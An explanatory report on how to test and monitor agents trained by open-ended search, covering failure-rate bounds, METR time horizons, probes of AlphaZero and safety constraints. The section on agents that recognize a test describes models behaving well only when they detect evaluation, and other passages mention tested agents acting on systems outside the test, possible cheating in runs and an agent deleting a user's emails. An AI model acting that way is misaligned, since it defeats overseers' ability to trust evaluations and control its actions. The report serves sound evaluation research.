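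Freezing an agent's parameters doesn't fully solve the problem if the agent, like AdA, keeps learning through its memory. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA's scores rose on more than 80% of the test tasks when it had more attempts at them. It kept improving with up to 13 attempts, although it never had more than six in training. A test that allowed only one attempt would have underestimated AdA's ability.

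### What a clean result establishes

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of the tasks in some distribution, and testers draw n tasks from it independently and at random. The chance that the agent passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so setting it equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

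After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.1%, which would still allow about 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The agent may be much better than that, but the tests don't establish it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

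A random sample of 1,000 tasks works equally well for a space of a million tasks or of 10⁴⁰, just as 1,000 random voters tell a pollster about as much about a large country as about a small one. But testers can't sample tasks that don't exist yet, such as POET's future courses.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a flawed agent will pass by luck. Suppose 200 successive checkpoints each fail on 0.1% of tasks, and developers test each one on 3,000 new tasks. About 5% of the checkpoints, or ten, will pass every test. A team that keeps training and retesting until it gets a clean result will need about 20 attempts on average, even if the agent never improves.

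### When the generator reacts to the agent

A task generator supplies plenty of tasks to test an agent on, but in XLand the agent's success rate on them would have been a poor measure of its ability because of how the generator chose them. Like AdA's no-op filter, it left out tasks on which the agent reliably got nothing. It also left out tasks the agent had mastered and tasks on which a random player did well. An agent's success rate on tasks selected this way mostly reflects the selection rule, because the tasks get harder as the agent improves.

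Drawing a fresh random sample avoids this bias, but the result may not apply to the tasks the agent meets next. Suppose an agent fails only on levels that have a ramp beside a pit, which make up one in 2,000 of the testers' levels. It has about a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and if it does, the testers conclude correctly that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of the levels they sample from. A generator that searches for high regret then finds the weakness and puts a ramp beside a pit in a fifth of its new levels. The agent now fails on about 20% of them, 200 times the testers' bound.

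An adaptive generator tends to produce related tasks. If POET-style mutation creates 3,000 test levels by making 100 variants of each of 30 parents, an agent that can handle one variant can probably handle most of the others from the same parent. Survey statisticians correct for this by replacing the sample size n with n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 levels count as about 275 independent ones. If the agent passes every level, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent levels. If the agent always passes or fails all the variants of a parent together, the levels count as only 30, and the bound is 10%.

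The results of repeated attempts at the same task can be strongly correlated. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Testers therefore learn much less from six attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of six tasks.

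Deliberately searching for failures usually finds more of them than random sampling does, so an adaptive test may be better at showing that an agent is unsafe. But if the search finds nothing, nobody can estimate a failure rate from that result without knowing how good the search was.

### What the XLand and AdA tests covered

Both DeepMind teams held tasks back from training and used them to test the finished agents.

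| | XLand agent (2021) | AdA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated size of the task space | More than 10³⁷ two-player games, and more than 10¹⁶ layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles | More than 10⁴⁰ tasks |
| Generated test tasks | 11,746 | 1,000 |
| Hand-written test tasks | 42 | 30 for one player, 28 for several |

The XLand tests combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven sets of co-players, so they covered less than one possible game in 10³³. That would not matter if the sample were random, but Stooke and colleagues deliberately didn't sample at random, because a few thousand random tasks might have missed much of XLand's variety. They limited each goal to three alternatives with at most three conditions each, and took equal numbers of games from categories ranging from fully cooperative to fully competitive. They chose worlds ranging from simple to complex, and added some with features they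 had seen too rarely, such as narrow doorways.

This design covers unusual kinds of game better than a random sample of the same size would. But any bound calculated from it applies to the researchers' mixture of tasks, which may differ from the tasks an agent would meet elsewhere. The tests also overlap, since each world and game appears seven times with different sets of co-players. If an agent's results were the same with all seven sets, no failures in 11,746 tests would give a bound of about 0.18%, as 1,678 tests would, rather than 0.03%.

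Stooke and colleagues reported percentiles of normalized scores because an average can be high even if an agent fails completely on a small share of tasks. The worst score isn't much use either if some tasks are impossible, since every agent scores zero on those. Their final agent scored 82% of the reference at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference was the best mixture of agents that the team had trained earlier for the tests.

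Percentiles can also hide failures. In the later generations, the researchers chose the best agent by its 10th-percentile score, which can be very high even if the agent scores zero on every task of some kind, as long as that kind makes up less than a tenth of the tests. The final agent earned no reward on about 5% of the test tasks. The researchers counted it as participating in the rest because it earned some reward, which could mean meeting its goal for only one of the 900 time steps.

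"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" reports that its agent earned some reward on every humanly solvable task. This result depends on the paper's conclusion that all the tasks where the agent earned nothing were impossible. Most of them required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one had a physics bug that put the object out of reach. But the agent also earned nothing on a very similar hand-written task that was possible. The other player in that task was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor, yet it earned reward only after about 30 minutes of extra training. Testers who remove failed tasks from the results have to judge which ones were really impossible, and the agent's failure is poor evidence for that.

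The hand-written tasks also revealed a failure that would be more worrying in a robot. In some of them, the agent had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place a player couldn't escape from, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to assume it could never be trapped. The generated tests couldn't reveal this because the researchers had made the test worlds in much the same way as the training worlds.

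The agent did cope with some new situations. In 500 tasks, the researchers changed its goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. It scored almost as well as an agent that had the new goal from the start.

All these scores depend on whether the agent achieved its own goal, so they would miss a habit like the warehouse agent's. The researchers examined only a few games to see how their agent treated other players.

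### Test suites that models outgrow

Language models have recently become too capable for a carefully built set of tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It gives models tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve to how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

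This works only if the suite includes tasks that the model mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so its limit was hard to determine. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

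As a test suite runs out of hard tasks, its results also become more sensitive to how researchers analyze them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting method that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

The 16-hour limit applied to METR's earlier suite, and in November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Measurement is still a problem, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are harder to calibrate too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to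 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. It recommends checking how well the time people take on a task tracks its difficulty for AI whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

About six and a half months passed between the notice and the new version. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. If that trend had continued, horizons would have roughly tripled while the old suite was out of date, so anyone building a replacement has to design it for models that don't exist yet.

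These models came from ordinary development, in which a company releases a new model every few months and testers at least know when there is something new to test. In an open-ended run, an agent could exceed what a test suite can measure at any time between two checkpoints.

METR measures ability by the length of task at which models succeed 50% of the time, but a safety test usually needs much greater reliability. METR does not report the length at which models succeed 99% of the time, partly because this would require many more tasks. Even an agent with a 99% success rate would fail about one task in every hundred.

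### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run that focused on capabilities.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, so that only unrecognized tests show how it behaves otherwise. If it recognizes 20.6% of 3,000 tests at random, about 2,380 informative ones remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.13%. If it recognizes 98%, only 60 remain, and the bound is 5%. Recognition probably isn't random, though. A scenario that tempts a model to do something terrible is likely to look more artificial than an ordinary task, so the model may recognize the most important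 tests most often. It may also recognize a test without writing that it has.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but realistic tests can be dangerous. In 2026, some evaluations caused real-world incidents when the agents being tested acted on computer systems outside the test.

XLand's generated tests looked like its training tasks, so nothing marked them as tests. But this similarity is also why they didn't contain a chasm. Tests that resemble training are likely to share the generator's blind spots, and the unusual tests that can expose those blind spots are easier for an agent to recognize.

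### Generating tests as fast as tasks

An optimist could reply that the process that generates endless tasks can also generate endless tests. Similarly, Sheth and colleagues propose safety benchmarks that change with the system, for example by becoming harder as it gains abilities. They also suggest specialized overseers that would keep learning alongside it.

Computation is not an obstacle to testing agents in a simulator. An AdA training episode lasted at most 1,800 steps, and its main run lasted 100 billion. Giving the agent 3,000 new test tasks after every billion steps would have added about 0.5% to the total number of steps. Testing the final agent on 3 million tasks, enough to bound its failure rate at one in a million, would have added about 5%. The developers could have repeated the smaller test whenever the generator changed, so the bound would never have been far out of date.

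Keeping pace with an endless stream of tasks is assumed here to mean that a program can mark the tests. In XLand, a program can check whether a yellow sphere is near a purple pyramid. METR also uses tasks with success criteria that a program can check, but it reports that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Nobody has a program that can decide whether an arbitrary action by an agent was harmful. If a language model does the marking, the result depends on how good that model's judgment is.

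Automated testing depends on the test generator producing the kinds of situation that matter, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an experiment in which METR asked AI models to design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation for experts is much harder than producing another game for XLand, and models may get better at it. For now, people still have to invent new kinds of test, though AI can generate many of a familiar kind.

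People are also the slow part of existing evaluations. METR says that its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks in practice because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. If an open-ended run produced a noticeably different agent every day, developers would be 7 to 14 versions ahead by the time evaluators finished testing one. Automating the review would close the gap only if the automated reviewer could recognize new ways of cheating. Developers could also pause the run until evaluators caught up. This requires no new testing technology, but it gives up some of the speed that made automatic task generation attractive.

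## How capabilities nobody planned are found

An unplanned capability is a skill that a trained agent has but that no designer specified or tested for. An ordinary test suite reveals such a skill only by luck, because it contains only tasks that somebody thought of. Researchers can look further by watching the agent in unusual situations, having an AI model invent new tasks, or examining the activity inside the agent's network. They can also give the agent extra training to see whether it can easily learn a skill it hasn't shown.

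### Watching the agent

The simplest method is to put the agent in a situation that training could not have produced and see what it does. Stooke and colleagues did this with their XLand agent. In one hand-written task, it had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there, and the program that made the training worlds never left out a necessary ramp. The agent moved around, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with part of it resting on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

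In another task, the black and yellow cubes both had to be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it arrived at a row and stopped. The agent never observes its reward, so it had to judge whether it had succeeded from what it saw.

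These episodes look like tool use and experimentation, though nobody had rewarded either directly. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have thrown objects to look for a hidden ramp, or may just tend to move things around when it doesn't know what to do. It failed other tasks that required several ramps. Each case study follows a single episode, so it shows that the behavior can happen but not how reliably. An observer could measure this by repeating the task in many worlds and checking whether the agent builds a ramp more often than a program that throws objects at random.

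An expert can also notice changes between checkpoints that nobody thought to measure. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero's chess developed as it trained by playing itself. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, looked at random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions. Before seeing the other results, he judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude idea of what the pieces were worth, that the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and that the version from step 64,000 understood king safety better.

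Few domains have experts like Kramnik, and people can watch only a tiny share of what an agent does. Each XLand agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, and a two-minute episode has 900 steps, so watching all of one agent's training at normal speed would take about 6,700 people watching continuously.

### Having a model invent the tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the search for revealing tasks. One language model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, which can be a copy of the same model. They repeat a loop:

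1. *Recall.* The scientist reads a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. *Propose.* The scientist writes a new family of tasks as program code, with instructions and a way of scoring answers. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. *Filter.* The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it seems interestingly new.
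4. *Test.* The subject attempts each task several times. A program marks tasks that have one right answer, and a language model judges the rest. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

Lu and colleagues first used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. In 5,000 rounds, the loop produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including code debugging, logic puzzles and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a new variant of a well-known logic riddle with 17 clues. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement. The search cost about ten cents per task. The number of tasks overstates the number of abilities found, because it includes tasks GPT-4o failed and many of the tasks test similar things.

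People recruited online then checked the results and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against their verdicts, the automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of the answers it accepted that were right with the share of the right answers that it accepted. A judge would score about 0.86 if people accepted 100 answers and it accepted 88 of those plus 17 others.

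The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less on very difficult tasks. Excess generosity is tolerable in a search for dangerous abilities, where a false alarm only requires a second look, but it is worse in a search for weaknesses, because the judge will miss some of them. The tasks can also be flawed. One task published as a success asks for a solid object that matches three drawings. On the plainest reading, the front view makes the object 7 units tall and the side view makes it 5, and GPT-4o's answer doesn't mention the conflict.

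The method's findings depend heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Lu and colleagues switched the scientist to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many were more unusual, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections, but this doesn't show that the collections were complete, since about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and running the method alongside existing safety tests.

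Developers could rerun a stored archive of tasks on every checkpoint of an open-ended run. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave an archive of 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, which did much worse on multi-step reasoning but came closer to the stronger model on imaginative writing. They then ran a new search aimed at Llama and found problems suited to that model, including a logic puzzle that sent it into an endless loop. A stored archive shows how agents differ on old tasks, but finding a skill that appears late in a run may require a new search.

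All these tasks were text questions with a single reply. To examine an XLand agent this way, the scientist would have to build worlds and games, and someone would have to check that they were correct.

### Probing for concepts across checkpoints

An agent's network may contain information that its behavior doesn't reveal. A probe is a simple model trained to detect a particular concept in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero throughout a one-million-step training run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

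After each of its main layers, AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a list z of 16,384 numbers. For a concept such as how well protected the king is, the probe computes w · z + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match the concept's true value, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The researchers then test the probe on new positions. Its score is

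r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average value)

McGrath and colleagues used concepts from the chess program Stockfish and wrote 116 more. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and checkpoint they examined. A score of 1 means the probe predicts the concept's value perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

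Many concepts became easier to detect in AlphaZero's network with probes starting around training step 32,000. Probes for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position did very badly early on, began to improve substantially after step 16,000 and scored above 0.75 by step 64,000. AlphaZero's play changed in the same period, as it adopted recognizable openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

AlphaZero's network only has to suggest moves and estimate who will win, while a separate search procedure looks ahead. But a probe could also read from the network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself had learned to look at least one move ahead, which the designers had not asked for.

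A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, but similar concepts did not always lead to the same choice of moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black, and the other two strongly preferred another.

Probes might provide early warning. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combines probes with behavioral tests to study AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One of the concepts was the bridge, a pattern that links two pieces. AlphaZero learned to use bridges to win about 60% of the way through training, but its network contained information related to them earlier. If dangerous skills develop in the same way, developers could notice one forming before the agent could use it.

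A high probe score doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies the concept, and that there is no set score at which a concept counts as present. A low score can also mislead, because the network may store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. In well-trained networks, some concepts about threats were easy to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones, so anyone who checked only the last layer could have missed them.

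Probes also find only concepts that somebody has defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) avoids this limit in chess by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's activations without human labels. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it was absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the concepts through puzzles. Chess suits this approach because a player can test whether an idea helps to win. A new concept about, say, how an agent treats bystanders would be harder to check.

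### Looking for goals inside a policy

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the agent behaves differently. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese near the upper right corner.

Researchers first studied the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A statistical model based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the walk. It therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different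 circumstances.

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values that roughly preserves the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels influenced the agent's choice, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mostly through the position of the cheese, though apparently not entirely.

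Mini and colleagues then raised one activation out of 32,768. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They could not steer it everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

Finding the cheese channels was easier than finding an unplanned goal would be. The researchers already knew how the agent misbehaved and what objects were in the maze. The channels also represent the cheese, the intended goal. In mazes of the same size, the upper right corner never moves, so a person comparing the grids would see no change that could reveal the agent's goal of reaching it.

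### Networks that a search has invented

Ecoffet and colleagues warn that existing interpretability tools may not fit architectures invented by a search, and the maze study shows why. The network in that study was convolutional, so it processed an image in small patches and kept the results arranged like the image. A person could see the cheese in the channels only because of this arrangement.

The XLand agent was also easier to interpret because its engineers had built in a module that estimates the return from each alternative in the agent's goal. In one episode, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It was pursuing the floor option when it saw the sphere. The estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the agent changed course. Stooke and colleagues could follow this decision as it happened, but nobody would know which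 numbers in an invented network, if any, were estimates of this kind.

Probes depend less on the architecture because they need only activations and labeled inputs. Stooke and colleagues used another fairly general method on the XLand agent, grouping similar internal states and checking whether each group had something in common. Using 30,000 episodes, they found that the agent's network clearly represented whether the agent was currently earning reward. Methods like these could show what information an unfamiliar network contains, but an inspector would still have to work out how the network uses it. If the network rewrote its own connections as it worked, probes could quickly go out of date.

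Ecoffet and colleagues call for automatic ways to understand new architectures, although they think interpretability is too poorly defined to turn easily into a machine learning problem. In the meantime, they suggest applying existing interpretability methods to agents from current open-ended searches. This would show how well the methods handle unexpected behavior, but as long as people still design the agents' networks, it would not show how well they handle architectures invented by a search.

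### Drawing out skills that the agent doesn't show

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because nothing in the test brought the skill out. Elicitation means giving the agent extra help, such as advice, more attempts or further training, to find out which. Lu and colleagues used a light form of elicitation by having each subject reason step by step.

Stooke and colleagues gave the XLand agent 100 million more training steps on each of several hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes per task. They also trained a new network from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps. On average, the XLand agent scored 39% of the highest conceivable return before the extra training and 77% after it. The new network averaged 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks.

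Extra training can teach an agent a new skill as well as reveal one it already had, so the agent must be compared with a new network trained on the same task. If the new network learned just as quickly, the experiment would show only that the task was easy to learn. But the XLand agent's earlier training had evidently brought it close to skills it did not yet have, such as leading another player to a particular floor. Safety assessors should care about skills this close, since anyone with a copy of the agent and half an hour of computation could add them.

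Assessors could record how much more training an agent needs to reach a given level on a worrying task. A hypothetical agent might need 800 million more steps at checkpoint 10, 200 million at checkpoint 20 and 50 million at checkpoint 30. An ordinary test would score it zero at all three checkpoints, so it would not show the trend.

Elicitation by training works only for a task that somebody has thought of and can score. A failure also shows little about what the model could do with more help than the assessors gave it, which somebody else might provide.

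### How long a skill can go unseen

All of these methods examine an agent at particular moments, so a new skill may exist for some time before anyone looks for it. If McGrath and colleagues had examined AlphaZero at only ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would have been at step 100,000. By then many concepts had emerged and AlphaZero had adopted standard openings. It took only about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run, to go from treating one of the most popular first moves as no better than the others to fully adopting it.

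In this invented example, an agent trains for 32 days at XLand's speed of 50,000 steps per second, or about 4.3 billion steps per day. Every k days, its developers test it by giving a copy 100 million steps of extra training on each of 40 worrying tasks. Each round of tests takes 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours on the same kind of hardware. The developers have the results a day after each round starts, and the main run continues while they wait.

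If rounds of tests start every k days and results take one day, a skill that appears just after a round starts will go unseen for k + 1 days. If skills are equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay is k/2 + 1 days.

| Interval k | Rounds of tests | Extra computation, as a share of the main run | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 8 | 23% | 3 days | 5 days |
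| 2 days | 16 | 46% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 1 day | 32 | 93% | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| 12 hours | 64 | 185% | 1.25 days | 1.5 days |

Halving k, the interval between tests, always doubles the amount of testing, but the benefit shrinks each time. Going from four days to two shortens the longest delay by two days, while going from one day to 12 hours shortens it by only half a day. At that point, faster tests would help more than more frequent ones. If the developers paused the main run during each round, daily tests would stretch the 32-day run to about 64 days.

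The figures in the table are for tests that always find a skill if it is there. If each round instead has an independent chance q of finding it, the average delay is k/2 + k(1/q − 1) + 1 days. With daily tests and q = 25%, this is 4.5 days. Testing every 12 hours reduces it to 2.75 days, while improving the tests until q = 50% reduces it to 2.5 days without any extra rounds. But if none of the tests can detect the skill, q is zero and testing more often will not help.

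If developers save checkpoints more often than they test them, they can investigate a newly found skill with little extra testing. Suppose they save a checkpoint every hour, and a test on day 20 finds a skill that was absent on day 16. If the skill persisted once it appeared, they can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough to find which of the 96 hours the skill appeared in. They can then look at what the agent was practicing at the time, provided they also saved the tasks.

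## Whether safety constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search

Developers who find a dangerous skill in an open-ended run could forbid the tasks that taught it or delete the agents that have it. Some skeptics think such safeguards will either fail or restrict the search so much that it loses its value. The second worry comes from research on stepping stones, the intermediate results that lead a search to something valuable. Stepping stones often look useless when a search first finds them.

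### Why useless-looking results matter

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a hypothetical evolutionary algorithm that selects creatures for how fast they walk. If a creature grows a precursor to wings that doesn't make it walk faster, the algorithm discards it, along with whatever might have come from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that an objective can even stop a search from reaching that same objective, a problem the paper calls deception.

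The usual demonstration is a simulated robot in a maze. If the algorithm favors robots that finish close to the exit, they collect in dead ends near it, because the way out of a dead end first leads away from the exit. Novelty search ignores the exit and favors robots that finish somewhere new. It scores a robot x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviors seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

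Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behavior, and in a maze the "behavior" is the robot's final position. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compares novelty search with surprise search, which favors behavior unlike what one would predict from earlier generations. It reports that selecting for closeness to the exit solved the most deceptive maze in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and surprise search in 67.

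The website Picbreeder is a less artificial example. Visitors evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing their favorites from 15 candidates, and they can build on pictures others have published. Users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012) reports that the same evolutionary algorithm, with the skull as its target, failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The comparison favors the users, since they weren't looking for a skull and would have been content with any picture they liked. POET's walker, which got better on flat ground by practicing on stumps, is a fairer example.

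If people can't recognize stepping stones in advance, designers who forbid part of a search can't know which later discoveries depend on that part. This is a reasonable worry, but the maze experiments don't test it directly. They compare searches without a goal to searches under constant pressure towards one, which discard nearly everything that doesn't resemble the goal. A safety rule might remove only a small part of the search space.

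### What a ban costs on a small grid

In this invented example, each open square is a kind of behavior. One mutation moves the search to an adjacent square, but not diagonally.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | open | open | wall | Goal |
| 2 | open | wall | open | wall | open |
| 3 | open | wall | open | wall | open |
| 4 | open | wall | wall | wall | open |
| 5 | open | open | open | open | open |

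A search that favors closeness to the goal moves from A1 to C1, two squares short of the goal, and gets stuck. The only route to the goal goes down column A, along row 5 and up column E, and takes 12 moves.

Banning C3 does not block or lengthen the route to the goal, because C3 is a dead end, but banning C5 makes the goal unreachable. A designer would have no reason to think C5 is valuable, since it is farther from the goal in a straight line than the start is. If the grid had a sixth row of open squares, the search could go around C5, and the ban would only lengthen the route from 12 moves to 14.

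How much a ban limits the search therefore depends on how many routes lead to each result. If a ban has an independent 30% chance of blocking each route, it has a 30% chance of blocking a result with one route and about a 0.2% chance of blocking a result with five. Extra routes give little protection when they share a stepping stone, though, as they often do. In evolution experiments, the test for equal numbers in Avida had many routes, while growth on citrate in Lenski's bacteria apparently had few.

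Developers could estimate how much a particular ban hinders a search by forking a run. If 18 of 20 copies reach some result without the ban and 17 of 20 reach it with the ban, the ban probably does little to prevent that result. The experiment can't show how the ban affects results that nobody has reached yet, which are what make open-ended search promising.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues argue more generally in *Position* that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety "necessarily degrades the third", a trade-off they call an "impossible triangle". They define speed as the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty as how original the artifacts are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

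They don't derive this from their definitions but illustrate it with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a user's emails. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry, about one for every ten or eleven skills. Without the vulnerability rate of a slower-growing registry for comparison, nobody can tell whether the speed was responsible.

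The claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all improve together is, taken literally, false for any search that wastes effort. Suppose 30% of a robot's trials go to controllers almost identical to ones that have already crashed. A filter that skips them prevents crashes and leaves more time for new controllers, so all three improve. The claim could hold only for a search that has no such waste left and whose artifacts can do harm. POET's artifacts can't.

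A weaker version of this claim follows from the limits of human attention. If people must review every artifact and each review takes h hours, a team with R reviewer-hours a day can approve at most R/h artifacts a day. With 80 hours a day, the team could review 160 familiar artifacts at half an hour each, or 20 strange ones at four hours each. With the same staff and tools, going faster at the same level of novelty would mean skipping reviews. But doubling the staff, or halving the review time with better tools, would double both numbers, so the limit can be raised.

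The practical advice Sheth and colleagues draw from the triangle doesn't depend on the triangle being a law. They want designers to choose the balance openly for each application, with more freedom in art or games and less in drug discovery. They also say society needn't hold back creativity until it fully understands safety.

### Where a constraint acts

If the behavior at C5 is dangerous only in the physical world, designers can let the search pass through C5 in a simulator and not release any agent found there. The search still reaches the goal, whereas a rule that forbids the generator from producing C5 would have blocked it.

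| What the rule restricts | Example | Harm it doesn't prevent | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | The generator may not write tasks about making pathogens | Harm from anything the rule fails to describe | Potentially the highest, since the search never sees what lay beyond |
| Evaluating | A monitor refuses to run a controller that it expects to break the robot | Harm that the monitor fails to predict | High if the monitor is too cautious |
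| Keeping | The system tests an agent but gives it no offspring | Harm during the test | Loses the agent's descendants, but can still use the test results |
| Acting outside the sandbox | Agents train without internet access | Harm after an escape | Low if the simulator is good, high if the tasks need the outside world |
| Releasing | A company doesn't ship an agent that fails its safety tests | Harm during training, or after theft | Close to none |

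Rules that act later generally restrict the search less, but they leave more time for something to go wrong. The right choice depends on how the artifact does harm. A simulated robot that knocks people over is harmless while it stays in the simulator, so a rule about release may be enough. A recipe for a deadly virus is dangerous as soon as somebody can read it, which is a reason to limit what the generator may produce.

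Restricting the generator can also harm safety, because it may remove the levels that would have revealed that the agent had learned a wrong goal, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much each artifact may differ from the one before, so that people have time to understand it. This limit doesn't permanently forbid any region, and on the grid it would only slow the search down. It would restrict the search more where a valuable result can be reached only by one large jump.

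#### Trying only what is probably safe

Sheth and colleagues propose restricting evaluation with methods from safe exploration, the branch of reinforcement learning concerned with avoiding accidents during learning. One method is to try only behaviors within a small distance of those already known to be safe. Others involve calculating how confident one can be that an untried behavior is safe.

Suppose engineers adjust one setting, x, of a physical robot. They measure a safety score for each setting they try, and a score below 0 means damage. They know that the score never changes by more than 2 when x changes by 1. A trial at x = 0 gives a score of 6, so every setting up to x = 3 must be safe. A trial at x = 3 gives 4, which extends the known safe range to x = 5. Suppose also that settings between 6 and 8 would damage the robot, and that the best setting, which is safe, is at 9. If the engineers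 try only settings they know are safe, they will approach 6 in smaller and smaller steps and never reach 9.

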